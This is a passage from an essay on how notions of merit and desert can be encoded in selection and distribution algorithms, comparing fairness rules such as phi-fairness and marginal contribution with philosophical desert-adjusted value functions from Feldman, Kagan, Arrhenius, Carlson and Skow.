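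Singh and colleagues see an advantage in this, because fairness increases the incentive to learn about the neglected group. The fair portal would gain 0.99 from identifying the best candidate, while a portal that always recommends the familiar candidate would gain only 0.1. They have not proved that fairness has this effect in general. Until the fair portal has more information, nine in ten of its recommendations are useless to the employer, which is a good reason to set φ below 1.

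Two experiments suggest that the losses from fairness are ordinarily much smaller. In the first, Singh and colleagues ranked sets of 40 films from the MovieLens database, taking a film's average rating as its merit and giving the program only a tenth of the ratings. Full fairness lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2 per cent under the most extreme settings they tried. They note that the industry would regard a 2 per cent drop as substantial.

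In the second, they built a system that recommended papers to people attending a computer science conference in 2020. They randomly assigned users to an ordinary ranking (213 people) or a fully fair one (248 people). The fair ranking roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure. Users in both groups looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations. Those with the fair ranking read 28 per cent fewer abstracts on average but saved more bookmarks, and none of the differences in engagement was statistically significant. With so few users, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in engagement. It is also weak evidence about hiring, where a poor choice does far more harm than a wasted click.

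All of this depends on the statistical model. If the model underrates a group, a fully fair ranking will too. Singh and colleagues want designers to state their moral and factual assumptions openly in the model. An admissions officer who suspects that private tutors inflate rich applicants' scores should state what range of ability she thinks a given score indicates for a rich applicant and for a poor one, rather than simply subtract points. Others can then challenge her estimates.

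### What a person adds to a group

The rules so far treat each person's merit as fixed, whoever else is selected, but it often isn't when an institution picks a team. Suppose a clinic wants staff who can talk to its patients, and values a team by the number of foreign languages it covers. Two applicants speak Spanish and one speaks French. An applicant's Shapley value is the average number of languages she adds across every order in which the three could join. Each Spanish speaker's value is 0.5, because she adds a language only when she joins before the other Spanish speaker. The French speaker always adds a language, so her value is 1.

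Kleine Buening, Segal and colleagues (2022), in *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection*, argue that the Shapley value gives too much weight to teams that nobody would choose. They replace it with the expected marginal contribution, which weights each team by how likely the institution is to select it:

EMC(i) = Σ π(a) × [U(a + i) − U(a)]

The sum runs over every possible team a. π(a) is the probability that the institution's policy selects that team, U(a) is the team's expected value to the institution, and a + i is the same team with person i added.

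In one example, an employer chooses among four engineers. Alice and Bob together are worth 2, Alice and Carlos are worth 1, Carlos and David are worth 1, and every other combination is worth nothing. The Shapley values are 1/6 for Alice, 0 for Bob, 0 for Carlos and −1/6 for David. But the employer would always rather have Alice than David. If it never takes David without Alice, and chooses evenly among the remaining options, the expected marginal contributions are 3/12 for Alice, 1/12 for Bob, −1/12 for Carlos and −2/12 for David. Bob now ranks above Carlos, because part of Carlos's value came from working with David.

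Under this measure, anyone the employer is certain to select has an expected marginal contribution of zero, because adding a person who is already on the team changes nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the problem by removing two people from every team before comparing what each would add.

They call a selection policy meritocratic if it meets two conditions:

- Whenever one person is more likely to get in than another, taking the first and not the second is worth at least as much as the reverse.
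- Making sure that any given person gets in would not raise the expected value of the selection.

A policy that always picks the single most valuable team passes both tests. A policy that always picks Carlos and David also passes, although that team is worth half as much as Alice and Bob. Replacing David with Alice gives a team worth 1, which is no improvement, and replacing Carlos with Alice makes the team worse. I find it hard to call this policy "meritocratic", because it selects David over Alice even though Alice has the most merit and David the least by both measures of contribution.

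Kleine Buening and colleagues tested such policies in a simulation of university admissions. They built the simulator from application and exam records from 2017 to 2020 for a five-year master's programme at a Norwegian university, because they could not observe how rejected applicants would have done. It produced 5,000 past students, whose exam results the faculty could learn from, and 200 new applicants to choose among. The faculty wanted good results in three compulsory courses, preferably balanced across the three, and incurred a small penalty for each student it admitted. The researchers ran the simulation five times and averaged the results.

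Two methods that could decide on each applicant separately, taking into account who else was likely to get in, gave the faculty the highest value and were nearly meritocratic. Admission by a single formula based on school grades and points produced a far less valuable class and often preferred applicants who added less value. Random selection gave the lowest value. The researchers then required admission rates for men and women to differ by no more than 10 percentage points. Under this limit, every method except random selection produced a less valuable class and more often preferred applicants who added less value.

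The result for the formula is more interesting, because most applicants would call a published formula a fair procedure. A formula treats two applicants with identical grades the same, but an institution that cares about marginal contribution may take one and reject the other because the class already has enough people like the second. The fall in value under the gender requirement is less surprising, because limiting a method that already finds the best class can only lower the class's value or leave it unchanged, and the researchers measured merit by that same value. The applicants were simulated, so the experiment shows how the definitions behave but is weak evidence about real students.

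Calculating each applicant's contribution exactly is also impractical. With 200 applicants there are about 10⁶⁰ possible classes, too many for any computer to check, so the researchers estimated each contribution from 40 sampled classes at a time.

### Whether selection by merit gives people what they deserve

All these rules favour people who are likely to perform well. Suppose an orchestra has one vacancy for a violinist. Lena practised hard for twenty years and was the best player in the country until an injury last spring. Marc learned easily, practises little and is now slightly better than she is. If the orchestra is sure that he is better and defines merit as playing well, every rule above allows it to choose Marc, and full φ-fairness requires it to. Most people would accept that choice without thinking Marc deserves the seat more than Lena.

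Under these rules, past conduct matters only as evidence. Singh and colleagues define an applicant's merit as future performance on the job, and treat grades and references as signals of it. If a blood test predicted performance better, an employer following this approach would have no reason to keep considering grades. A desert rule would still need the record of what a person did, because that record is about the desert base itself. Woodgate and Ajmeri also connect desert with past behaviour, and give this as one reason utilitarianism, which considers only future consequences, can conflict with desert.

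A defender could say that the desert base is the applicant's present ability, already a fact about her, and that future performance only measures it. King's view that merit and desert are not really different would support this. The reply works fairly well for Marc, provided that desert does not require responsibility, but it works badly for marginal contribution. What a person deserves is supposed to depend on facts about that person, yet if a second French speaker applies to the clinic, the first one's Shapley value falls from 1 to 0.5 although nothing about her has changed.

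People's judgements of reward also seem to differ from the Shapley value. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite an experiment by Greg d'Eon and Kate Larson in which participants dividing rewards gave more weight to what each person could achieve alone. At the clinic, each of the three applicants covers one language on their own, so someone who judged only this way would rate them equally.

This literature uses the word "merit" even more broadly. Singh and colleagues allow it to stand for need, as in disaster relief. Heuss and colleagues say that an item's merit shows how much exposure it deserves, but they define merit as relevance to a search. A φ-fair ranking of flood victims by need would be coherent, and it would put Tomas and Idris above Ruth. These formulas are best understood as rules for respecting an order of priority under uncertainty. They become desert rules only if the designer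 bases that order on desert, for example by ranking people by effort.

Selection by merit can still give rise to a complaint that resembles one about comparative desert. If the orchestra chose a worse player over Marc because that player was the conductor's nephew, Marc would have good reason to feel wronged. His complaint may rest on entitlement, because the orchestra advertised a fair audition, or on the idea that institutions should treat people according to relevant differences. Neither basis requires him to have earned his talent. The objections that nobody earns talent and that selection by merit can pass advantages down the generations therefore apply more to the system of rewards than to Marc's complaint.

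### Treating similar people similarly

One well-known proposal has a disputed connection with desert. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness through Awareness*, suggested that people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. In its usual form, the rule needs a metric d, which gives the distance between any two people for the purpose of the task:

difference in treatment between x and y ≤ d(x, y)

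If the metric places two applicants 0.1 apart, for example, their chances of an interview may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Finding the metric is the hard part, and Singh and colleagues developed their approach partly to avoid defining one.

Woodgate and Ajmeri say that work by Dwork and colleagues implements desert-based proportionalism, the view that rights should be proportional to individual effort. They describe the work as placing people in a metric space used to evaluate desert and judging fairness by the average distance between people from different groups. Elsewhere in their review, they list it under egalitarianism.

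The claim about desert is mistaken, or at least much too strong, because the rule limits how much two applicants' chances can differ without requiring the more deserving applicant to have the better chance. Suppose the metric measures effort, and one applicant scores 0.9 and another 0.8. A program that gives the first a 40 per cent chance of an interview and the second a 50 per cent chance satisfies the rule, because the chances differ by no more than the scores. Desert theorists would reject that result, and meritocratic fairness would also forbid it if effort counted as merit. The rule doesn't require proportional reward either, since a program that gives everyone the same chance satisfies it however much their efforts differ.

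The metric could also measure ability, need or credit risk instead of effort, and the rule would work the same way. This may explain why the review could list the work under two principles. The emphasis on group averages is another problem, because Singh and colleagues describe this kind of fairness as comparing individuals directly, not in aggregate.

The rule could still form part of a desert principle. With a metric based on effort, it would stop a program from treating two people very differently because one worked a few minutes longer. The designer would have to add that more effort never leads to worse treatment, and specify how much treatment should improve with effort. The framework by Dwork and colleagues is the only applied one that Woodgate and Ajmeri list under proportionalism, so without it their review contains no working example of a desert principle.

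## Weighing welfare by what people deserve

The rules for selecting people restrict how a program pursues another goal, such as on-time deliveries or good exam results. A designer can instead build desert into the goal itself. Suppose a program picks the option that produces the most welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. If welfare counts for more when it goes to someone who deserves it, the program will favour deserving people without a separate rule.

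Philosophers developed this idea to answer an objection to utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism holds that an act is right if and only if it maximises the sum of everyone's well-being, regardless of who gets what. In *Adjusting utility for justice*, first published in 1995, Feldman (1997) imagines a world of Haves and Have Nots. The Haves stole everything they enjoy from the Have Nots and treat them cruelly. The Have Nots have suffered all their lives and are kind to everyone. Someone can give extra goods to either group, and the total pleasure will be the same either way. A utilitarian has no reason to prefer the Have Nots, and would have a duty to choose the Haves if they enjoyed the goods slightly more.

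Feldman's theory, justicism, still requires people to maximise value, but the value of a pleasure or pain depends on both how much of it a person receives and how much they deserve. If someone deserves pleasure, their pleasure counts for more and their pain is worse. If they deserve pain, their pleasure counts for less and their pain is less bad. If they deserve neither, both keep their ordinary value. Feldman's desert bases include moral worth, past effort and having had too little pleasure so far. They also include rights, which are closer to entitlement than to desert.

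### Three readings of Feldman's theory

Persson (1997), in *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values*, pointed out that this theory can be read in three ways. Suppose Ana deserves 8 units of welfare, Ben deserves 2, and a program has 10 units to divide between them. The pair (8, 2) means giving Ana 8 and Ben 2.

Under the "merit-idea", value depends on the size of a person's desert, so a unit counts for more the more its recipient deserves. ("Merit" here means how much someone deserves, and has nothing to do with being qualified.) A simple version is a weighted sum, where w is the welfare each person receives:

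V = 0.8 × w(Ana) + 0.2 × w(Ben)

Each unit adds four times as much to the score if it goes to Ana rather than Ben, so the program gives her all ten. That division scores 8, while giving Ana eight units and Ben two scores 6.8. The program would give Ana everything even if it had a thousand units, although Ben deserves something too.

Under the "fit-idea", value depends on how closely people's welfare matches what they deserve. A simple version subtracts a point for every unit of mismatch:

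V = −|w(Ana) − 8| − |w(Ben) − 2|

The program now chooses (8, 2), which scores 0, over (10, 0), which scores −4.

The third reading combines the two, for example by multiplying each person's mismatch by how much they deserve. The program would still choose (8, 2), but the penalty for a missing unit would be 8 points in Ana's share and 2 in Ben's.

Feldman's written principles suggest the merit-idea, but the values he assigns to lives do not. He says that a person who deserves 100 units of pleasure has a life worth 200 if they receive all 100, and −49 if they receive only one. Arrhenius notes in *Desert as Fit* that the second figure contradicts Feldman's own principle. If deserving pleasure makes it better, one unit of deserved pleasure cannot have negative value.

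Carlson (1997), in *Consequentialism, Distribution and Desert*, found a more serious problem. Suppose two people each deserve 100 units, but there are only 100 units to share. Feldman assigns a value of 200 to a person getting the 100 units they deserve and −50 to their getting nothing, so giving everything to one person is worth 150. Carlson reads Feldman's graph as valuing 50 units at about 60, so an equal split is worth only about 120. On this reading, a theory meant to make utilitarianism more just favors giving everything to one of two equally deserving people.

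The philosopher Peter Vallentyne instead takes the same graph to show that 50 units are worth 75, which makes the two divisions equally good. Feldman's figure of −49 for one unit fits Carlson's reading better, because a straight line from −50 to 200 would give −47.5. But even on Vallentyne's reading, justicism does no better here than ordinary utilitarianism, which is also indifferent between the two divisions.

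Carlson draws two requirements from such cases. When there is exactly enough to give everyone what they deserve, doing so should be the best division. When people are equally deserving, they should get equal shares. The weighted sum fails the first requirement when it gives Ana all ten units. Cooley (2000), in *Readjusting Utility for Justice*, also concludes that Feldman does not escape the original objection.

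### Kagan's curves

Kagan (2005), in *The Geometry of Desert*, begins with something like the merit-idea and explains why a form of fit must replace it. He imagines a factory explosion that injures two workers, Amos and Boris. They are in equal pain, and there is only one dose of painkiller. If neither was at fault, it seems right to flip a coin. But if Boris caused the explosion through negligence, most people would give the dose to Amos.

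One way to capture this judgement is to multiply each person's gain by a number that is smaller the more they are at fault. Suppose Larry's multiplier is 0.8 and Tom's is 0.6 because he is more at fault. A gain of 10 units for Larry then counts as 8, and a gain of 15 for Tom counts as 9. It is better to help Tom, because his larger gain outweighs his greater fault.

The method gives implausible results for people who deserve to suffer. Kagan's example is Dorian, a man so vicious that his multiplier is −0.3. Each additional unit of his suffering then makes the world better from the point of view of desert, without limit. Even people who think Dorian deserves to suffer believe that at some point he will have suffered enough.

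Kagan therefore draws a graph for each person, with their welfare on the horizontal axis and how good it is, from the standpoint of desert, that they have it on the vertical axis. The line rises to a peak at the level the person deserves and falls on both sides. Ana's peak is at 8 and Ben's is at 2. He thinks it is less than ideal even for good people to have more than they deserve, though he accepts that others would let the line level off past the peak for the very virtuous.

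The slopes matter as well as the peaks. If either a saint or a sinner must end up 10 units short of what they deserve, Kagan thinks it is clearly better for the sinner to fall short. If one of them must have 10 units too many, he thinks it is better for the saint to have them. So as people become more virtuous, the left side of their mountain gets steeper and the right side gets gentler. Kagan calls this "bell motion" because the mountain swings like a bell.

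The sides can also be straight or curved. On a straight side, each further unit of welfare away from the peak lowers the value of the outcome by the same amount. Kagan finds it more plausible that this amount grows with distance from the peak, so that a unit matters more for someone far from what they deserve than for someone who almost has it.

### When there is too little to share

Suppose the program has only 6 units for Ana and Ben, who together deserve 10. Any division will leave them 4 units short in total, and functions that lead to the same division of 10 units now lead to different divisions of 6.

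The absolute penalty, which corresponds to straight sides with the same slope for everyone, produces a tie here, as it did for the two applicants who each deserved $10,000. It gives a score of −4 to (6, 0), (5, 1), (4, 2) and even (8, −2), where Ben suffers so that Ana can have everything she deserves. Adding bell motion breaks the tie in Ana's favour because her slope becomes steeper, so each unit she lacks lowers the score more than each unit Ben lacks.

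A squared penalty corresponds to curved sides:

V = −(w(Ana) − 8)² − (w(Ben) − 2)²

It scores (6, 0) at −8, (5, 1) at −10 and (4, 2) at −16, so Ben gets nothing. Squaring spreads the shortfall evenly, which leaves each person 2 units short. With only 5 units, each would be 2.5 short, and Ben would have to fall to −0.5. A designer who does not want the program to harm Ben for Ana's sake therefore has to forbid it separately.

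If comparative desert is proportional, the right division is (4.8, 1.2), which gives each of them 60 per cent of what they deserve.

Arrhenius (2007), in *Meritarian Axiologies and Distributive Justice*, traces this disagreement to its source by setting out the assumptions behind the fit-idea one at a time. (He mostly says "merit" for what people deserve, because some philosophers insist that desert requires responsibility.) The value of a life is its welfare plus a separate value for fit, and the value of an outcome is the sum over everyone's lives. He then adds two principles for people who deserve the same amount:

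- The smaller the gap between what someone has and what they deserve, the greater the value of fit. Equal gaps have equal value, whether the person has too much or too little.
- Closing a gap by a fixed amount does more good when the gap is larger.

These principles meet both of Carlson's requirements. Suppose two people each deserve 10 units, one has 3 and the other has none, and there are 3 more units to give. The second person is further below what they deserve, so giving them the units does more good, and (3, 3) is better than (6, 0). In a larger group, evening out pair after pair leads to equal shares. Rendall goes further and argues that the priority view, on which benefits matter more for people who are worse off, is desert-adjusted utilitarianism for cases where nobody has any other claim.

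A program that always closes the larger gap between what people have and what they deserve creates a problem when people deserve different amounts. Arrhenius considers two people who deserve 8 and 4 units and have to share 6. The program gives the first person 4 units, which leaves both people 4 short, and then gives each of them one more. The result is (5, 1), so the first person has more than half of what they deserve and the second has only a quarter. The proportional division is (4, 2), which gives each person half.

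A proportional rule also gives odd results. Suppose one person deserves 100 units and has 1, while another deserves 1 unit and has none. The rule gives the next unit to the second person, who has the smaller fraction of what they deserve, although the first is 99 units short. Arrhenius finds both extensions unsatisfactory and adopts neither, so his final theory does not rank the ways of dividing 6 units between Ana and Ben.

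Carlson had proposed a complete formula. If a person deserves d units and receives w, the value of their life is:

- d + (w − d)ᵏ if they have at least what they deserve, with k between 0 and 1
- d − (d − w)ᵐ if they have less, with m greater than 1

With m = 2, this divides the 6 units as the squared penalty does. Persson objects that no value of m works well. If m is 2, some lives with plenty of welfare have no positive value. For example, Ana's life would be worth −1 if she had 5 of the 8 units she deserves. If m is close to 1, giving one person 10 units and another nothing is roughly as good as giving both of them 4.5.

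The formula also fails for small differences, because 1 raised to any power is 1. With ten units, it scores (9, 1) and (7, 3) as high as (8, 2), and it scores (8.5, 1.5) even higher. Carlson, who assumed whole numbers, noticed the problem and suggested replacing a difference of 1 with something like 1.1. A program that deals in money could avoid fractions by counting in cents, but the squared gap would then count a hundred times as much relative to what the person deserves.

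Skow (2011), in *How to adjust utility for desert*, describes the general difficulty as an "embarrassment of riches". It is easy to state the qualitative ideas, and too many functions satisfy them. He defends one function for people who deserve and have positive welfare. The following version matches the values that Skarsaune, in *Deservingness Transfers*, gives for it:

V = k × D × ln[(e/2) × (1 + W/D)]

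Here W is the welfare a person receives, D is the welfare they deserve, e is about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant k, which is different from Carlson's, converts welfare into value. When a person gets exactly what they deserve, the logarithm equals 1 and the value is k × D.

An extra unit of welfare adds roughly k / (1 + W/D) in value, which depends only on W/D, the fraction of their deserved welfare that the person already has. The best division therefore gives everyone the same fraction. With 6 units to divide and k = 1, (4.8, 1.2) scores 7.77, (4, 2) scores 7.70 and (6, 0) scores 7.55. Unlike Kagan's mountains, Skow's curve never turns down, so extra welfare always adds value.

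Vallentyne's distinction between absolute and marginal desert helps explain why Skow's formula and the squared penalty disagree. A person's absolute desert is the highest level of welfare they fully deserve, and their marginal desert is how strongly they deserve a particular extra unit. If someone deserves 5 units, Vallentyne finds it natural to think that they deserve the first more strongly than the fifth. Both functions give the first unit more weight than the fifth, but Ana's first small gain counts four times as much as Ben's under the squared penalty and the same as Ben's under Skow's formula.

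The functions also disagree when there is more than enough. This table shows what each one recommends if nobody may fall below zero:

| What the program maximises | 6 units | 10 units | 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | any division | any division | any division |
| Sum weighted 0.8 and 0.2 | (6, 0) | (10, 0) | (20, 0) |
| Fit, absolute penalty | any division where neither gets more than they deserve | (8, 2) | any division where neither gets less than they deserve |
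| Fit, squared penalty | (6, 0) | (8, 2) | (13, 7) |
| Skow's formula | (4.8, 1.2) | (8, 2) | (16, 4) |

An instruction to "weight by merit" could mean any row except the first. A designer who tests a program only when there is exactly enough for everyone would not notice the difference between the last three rows. Real funds seldom have exactly enough, so the designer should first decide how people ought to share a shortage or surplus, then find a function that gives that result.

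Sharing in proportion to desert, like proportional exposure, requires a scale with a true zero. Arrhenius knows of nobody who has shown how to construct such a scale for desert.

### Whether the function should compare people

Persson rejected all three readings of Feldman partly because none of them involves comparing one person with another. Suppose Ben has 9 units that nobody can take away, while Ana has exactly the 8 she deserves. Kagan discusses a case like this and thinks there is some reason to raise Ana above Ben, because she is more deserving but worse off. Non-comparative desert counts against raising her, since she would then have more than she deserves.

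Kagan believes that a full theory needs both kinds of desert. He also thinks that most people would state the comparative part as a ratio, so that someone who is twice as deserving should be twice as well off. Suppose, though, that Ben has become so vicious that he deserves −2 but is at −1, so he is suffering only half as much as he deserves. To keep the ratio, Ana must also have half of what she deserves, which is 4. The rule therefore requires Ana to have less than she deserves because Ben is suffering less than he deserves.

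Kagan's alternative compares how far each person has dropped from the peak of their own mountain. Comparative desert is satisfied when everyone has dropped by the same amount and on the same side, so that all have too much or all have too little. In the last example, Ana should have more than 8, because Ben also has more than he deserves. Kagan's alternative avoids the absurd result, but it does not support dividing the 6 units proportionally. If Ana's and Ben's mountains have the same slopes, equal drops mean equal shortfalls, and Ben gets nothing. If Ana's left side is steeper, as bell motion requires, Ben must fall below zero.

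Arrhenius doubts that a theory of desert needs comparative principles, since a value that never changes the final ranking of outcomes can be left out. In a case from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, two equally virtuous people both have less than they deserve, but one has more than the other. Hurka thinks that lowering the better-off person to the other's level would be an improvement in one respect. Arrhenius replies that even if it is, that person also moves further from what they deserve, so the outcome is still worse overall.

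He then argues that defenders of comparative desert face a dilemma. If they accept that extra welfare always makes an outcome better, then raising Ana's welfare is already an improvement, and they need no comparative principle to explain why. Or they can deny it, as many retributivists would. But suppose one vicious criminal has escaped to a life of luxury in the Caribbean, while another is serving a slightly lenient sentence. Comparative desert then provides a reason to free the second and give him a million dollars, which no retributivist would welcome.

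The dilemma doesn't cover every choice. Arrhenius's cases mostly change one person's welfare and hold everyone else's fixed. When a program has to choose between a gain for Ana and a slightly larger gain for Ben, a comparative principle could still affect which option is better, even if all welfare is good. His own theory doesn't settle the case of the 6 units. He suspects that a further non-comparative principle could, and Skow's formula shows that this is possible, because it produces proportional shares by adding up values calculated for each person separately. A designer who wants proportional sharing among people who all deserve something good therefore doesn't need a separate comparative rule.

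### Zero desert and deserved suffering

Most of the formulas so far assume that people deserve something good. Several fail when people deserve nothing or deserve to suffer.

Under Feldman's original principles, the pleasure and pain of people who deserve neither keep their ordinary value. If one such person enjoys 100 units of pleasure and another suffers 100 units of pain, the total value is zero, the same as if both had felt nothing. Carlson's second requirement rules this out, since the two are equally deserving. Arrhenius (2003) writes in *Feldman's Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism and Population Ethics* that Feldman later confirmed that his statement of these principles was confused.

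Proportional rules divide by the welfare a person deserves, so they give no answer when that amount is zero. Skow's formula also gives no answer in that case, and for a person who deserves something good, it fails once their suffering is as great as the welfare they deserve. A program that used Skow's formula to distribute a disaster fund would need a different rule for the people who are worst off.

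Penalties for mismatch apply at any level of desert, including negative levels, which makes them dangerous. If a designer enters −2 as what Ben deserves, a program that only minimizes mismatch will make him suffer until he reaches −2. Kagan calls people who accept negative levels retributivists. He calls people moderates if they think nobody deserves to suffer, however vicious, but would still help Amos before Boris. A designer who agrees with the moderates can set zero as the lowest level anyone can deserve.

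Someone who agrees with the retributivists still has to decide how much fit matters compared with welfare. Suppose the value of Ben's life is his welfare minus a penalty for mismatch:

V = w − λ × (w + 2)²

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 1, the best level for Ben is −1.5, so the program makes him suffer nearly as much as he deserves. With λ = 0.25, the best level is zero, and with any smaller weight he should be happy. Whether the program punishes Ben at all therefore depends on a number that a programmer might choose for convenience. Carlson's formula avoids this because more welfare always increases the value of a life. It still assigns unavoidable pain to those who deserve it, but extra pain by itself never counts as an improvement.

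Kagan also asks whether deserved suffering is good or only less bad than the alternatives, which he says depends on the height of the peaks. If all the peaks are above zero, people getting what they deserve is good, even when they deserve to suffer. If the peaks only reach zero, giving people what they deserve removes something bad but adds nothing good. The peaks could also be higher for people who deserve great happiness or great suffering, and Kagan doesn't choose among these three possibilities.

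Feldman adjusts the value of pain itself according to whether it is deserved. Hurka objects that if deserved pain is simply good, the right reaction to a deserved punishment is pure pleasure. He thinks people should feel both satisfied that justice is being done and pained at the suffering, which makes sense if the pain remains bad and its fit with what the person deserves is a separate good. Arrhenius is not convinced that this refutes Feldman, since one can regret what is bad for a person without thinking it bad overall. Counting the fit as a separate good is still easier to check in a program, because the program then records how much harm it accepts for the sake of desert.

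### Changing what people deserve

A program can improve the match between welfare and desert by changing either people's welfare or what they deserve. Skarsaune bases an objection on the second method. Two people, Happy Nasty and Unhappy Nice, are stranded on an island. Nobody can affect their welfare, but someone can leave them books that will make Happy Nasty a little more virtuous and Unhappy Nice a little less so.

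Suppose Happy Nasty has 10 units of welfare and comes to deserve 2 instead of 1, while Unhappy Nice has 1 unit and comes to deserve 9 instead of 10. By Skow's formula, the value of Happy Nasty's welfare rises from 2.7 to 4.2, and the value of Unhappy Nice's falls from 4.0 to 3.7. The total goes up by about 1.2, so the books should go to the island. A first-aid kit for Unhappy Nice would be better only if it gave her more than about 1.4 units, more than doubling her welfare.

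Skarsaune also describes a divided society whose rich and poor classes have fixed levels of welfare. State television could slowly make the rich more virtuous and the poor less so, and this would count as progress under desert-adjusted value. An automated system that recommends programmes could do the same without anyone intending it, if it were designed to maximise the fit between welfare and desert.

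Defenders of these theories could reply by forbidding people to make others less deserving. But Skarsaune asks why a theory that otherwise judges acts only by their outcomes should contain this one prohibition and none against theft or murder. Defenders could instead count making someone less deserving as a bad outcome. A milder form of the problem would remain, because parents and teachers would have reason to focus their moral efforts on naturally cheerful children, who are likely to be happy anyway, and neglect gloomy ones.

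A more radical reply is that nobody can affect what another person deserves. The philosopher Richard Arneson considers a view on which people deserve welfare only for what their own uncaused free will contributes to their efforts to do what they believe is right. This would protect desert from outside influence, but a conscientious Nazi could then deserve a great deal, while a kind, generous man who never thinks about right and wrong would get no credit for his kindness. The view implies that if the two were stranded on separate islands and only one could have a mosquito net, the Nazi should get it.

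Arrhenius had noticed a simpler version of the problem. If the value of fit depends only on the size of the gap between the welfare people have and the welfare they deserve, a person who has 10 units and deserves 10 adds more value than one who has 10 and deserves 20, so making the second person less virtuous would improve the world. He therefore limits his principles to comparisons between lives with the same level of desert. Skarsaune says that the objection apparently applies to Arrhenius too, but the principles Arrhenius keeps neither imply nor rule out that a transfer of virtue is an improvement.

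A more practical option is for the designer to fix each person's desert level just before the program acts. The program then gains nothing by corrupting Ana or reforming Ben, and the approach fits the usual view that people deserve things for what they have already done. It won't satisfy someone who thinks the value of an outcome depends on what people deserve in that outcome, and the levels would become out of date as people changed.

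### Changing how many people there are

Feldman also hoped that justicism would solve a problem about population size. Total utilitarianism leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. It implies that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better, because enough small amounts of welfare add up to a larger sum.

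Feldman's figures seem to block the repugnant conclusion. A million people who deserve and receive 100 units each are worth 200 million. People who deserve 100 and receive 1 are worth −49 each, so adding more of them lowers the total. But Feldman also assigns a value of 2 to a person who deserves 1 unit and receives it. Just over 100 million such people would be worth more than the million happy ones, and their lives might still be barely worth living. The defence works only if nearly everyone deserves much more than 1 unit. Arrhenius concludes that it is unclear whether justicism avoids the repugnant conclusion, and that the view has other implausible implications for population size.

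The height of Kagan's peaks also affects whether adding a person improves the world. If getting what one deserves is always positively good, and good enough to outweigh the pain, adding a vicious person who suffers as he deserves could make the world better. If the peaks only reach zero, an empty world is perfectly just, and desert by itself can never favour adding anyone. It counts against adding a person who would get even slightly more or less than they deserve.

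The same issue can arise in an ordinary fund if a program can influence the list of applicants. With 6 units to share between Ana and Ben, the best score under the absolute penalty is −4. If the program can find a reason to reject Ben's application, it can give Ana all 6 units and raise the score to −2. Skow's formula has the opposite fault, because it gives a small positive value to a deserving person even when their welfare is close to zero. With k = 1, adding another applicant who deserves 8 units and gets almost nothing raises the score by about 2.5.

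The designer of a relief fund can prevent both by having staff draw up a fixed list of people before the program runs, and having the program compare only ways of dividing the fund among them. That would not work for a program that advises a government on family benefits or fertility treatment, because its advice affects who will be born.

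## How desert fits with other theories of right action and justice

A moral theory can include desert by adjusting the value of welfare according to what people deserve, or by treating desert as a useful incentive, a duty to particular people or a product of just rules. Some philosophers replace desert with property rights. These views can lead to different payments even when everyone agrees about the facts.

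Suppose a printing firm uses a program to divide a $10,000 bonus pool between two workers with the same job. Greta did 60 per cent of last year's work and Kofi did 40 per cent, so let's say they deserve $6,000 and $4,000. Greta will work just as hard next year whatever she gets. The program predicts Kofi will produce $800 more for every extra $1,000 he receives. If the program maximises output alone, it gives him the whole pool.

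### Desert as an incentive

For classical utilitarians, desert matters only through the effects of rewarding and punishing people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes such a definition from the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. On this definition, saying that a man deserves a reward for his services to society means that rewarding him is expedient, because he and others will then offer similar services in future. Sidgwick may have meant this only as an account of what determinists would have to say.

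If output is a fair stand-in for welfare, this definition seems to favour Kofi, although he did less of the work. But other workers may try less hard if they learn that Greta got nothing. Paying by desert gives up $4,800 of predicted output, so it is the better policy if their reduced effort would cost the firm more than that.

Utilitarians can therefore often agree with ordinary judgements about desert, but for a reason that has little to do with Greta and that would disappear if the firm could keep the payments secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples where the treatment someone deserves is not the useful one. A popular man may deserve punishment even though everyone wrongly believes he is innocent and punishing him may cause nothing but outrage. Giving a hostage-taker half an hour of television time that he doesn't deserve may save a dozen lives.

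Judging institutions instead of single acts does not solve the problem. If people deserve whatever the most useful possible institution would give them, and that institution would be unfair, then they deserve its unfair burdens even if nobody has set it up.

### Desert as a duty

Deontologists can treat desert as a source of duties in its own right. The philosopher W. D. Ross, quoted in *Notes to Desert* (Feldman and Skow, 2015), reserved the word "justice" for the duty to bring about a distribution of happiness in proportion to merit. He counted this as one basic duty among several.

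In a later essay, Kagan asks what such a duty would require, though he is not a deontologist. The duty could be positive, requiring people to act, or negative, only forbidding certain acts. It could be a duty to a particular person or a duty to produce better outcomes. It could also concern non-comparative desert, comparative desert or both. That makes twelve possible duties, and Kagan examines four, all of them duties to particular people. He assumes that virtue makes people deserve a certain level of well-being, but says his main points also apply to particular rewards.

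The most obvious candidate is a duty to give people what they non-comparatively deserve. The duty can't always require the exact amount, because someone who can supply only 8 of the 10 units a person lacks should still supply the 8. Kagan therefore reads it as a duty to bring people as close as possible to what they deserve. The duty is stronger the further they fall short, and perhaps also the more virtuous they are. If the only options would leave a person 5 units short or 1 unit over, the second option better fulfils the duty.

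This duty causes problems when people have more than they deserve. If a woman deserves 100 units and has 110, others owe it to her to take 10 away. Perhaps she can waive her claim, as people who have too little surely can. But if people can always do that, a criminal can cancel the duty to punish him. A deontologist might say that the prohibition on harming innocent people outweighs the duty to take the 10 units away. Kagan points out that this prohibition may cover only undeserved harm, and by assumption she deserves less than she has.

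A duty to give people what they comparatively deserve has a similar problem. Suppose Ari and Becca both deserve 100 units, but Ari has 100 and Becca has 110. If only Ari's level can be changed, he has a claim to 10 more. If only Becca's level can be changed, he seems to have a right that someone take 10 from her, although this would not improve his well-being. Becca can't waive that right, because it belongs to Ari.

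A seemingly more modest principle might only forbid people to move anyone further from what they deserve, without requiring them to supply it. But this prohibition still allows someone to cut Becca, who deserves 100, from 110 to 99, since that brings her closer to 100. It also forbids an unexpected gift to a person who already has exactly what they deserve, unless that person waives the objection. A general duty to help people would not make the gift permissible, because deontologists usually rank prohibitions above positive duties.

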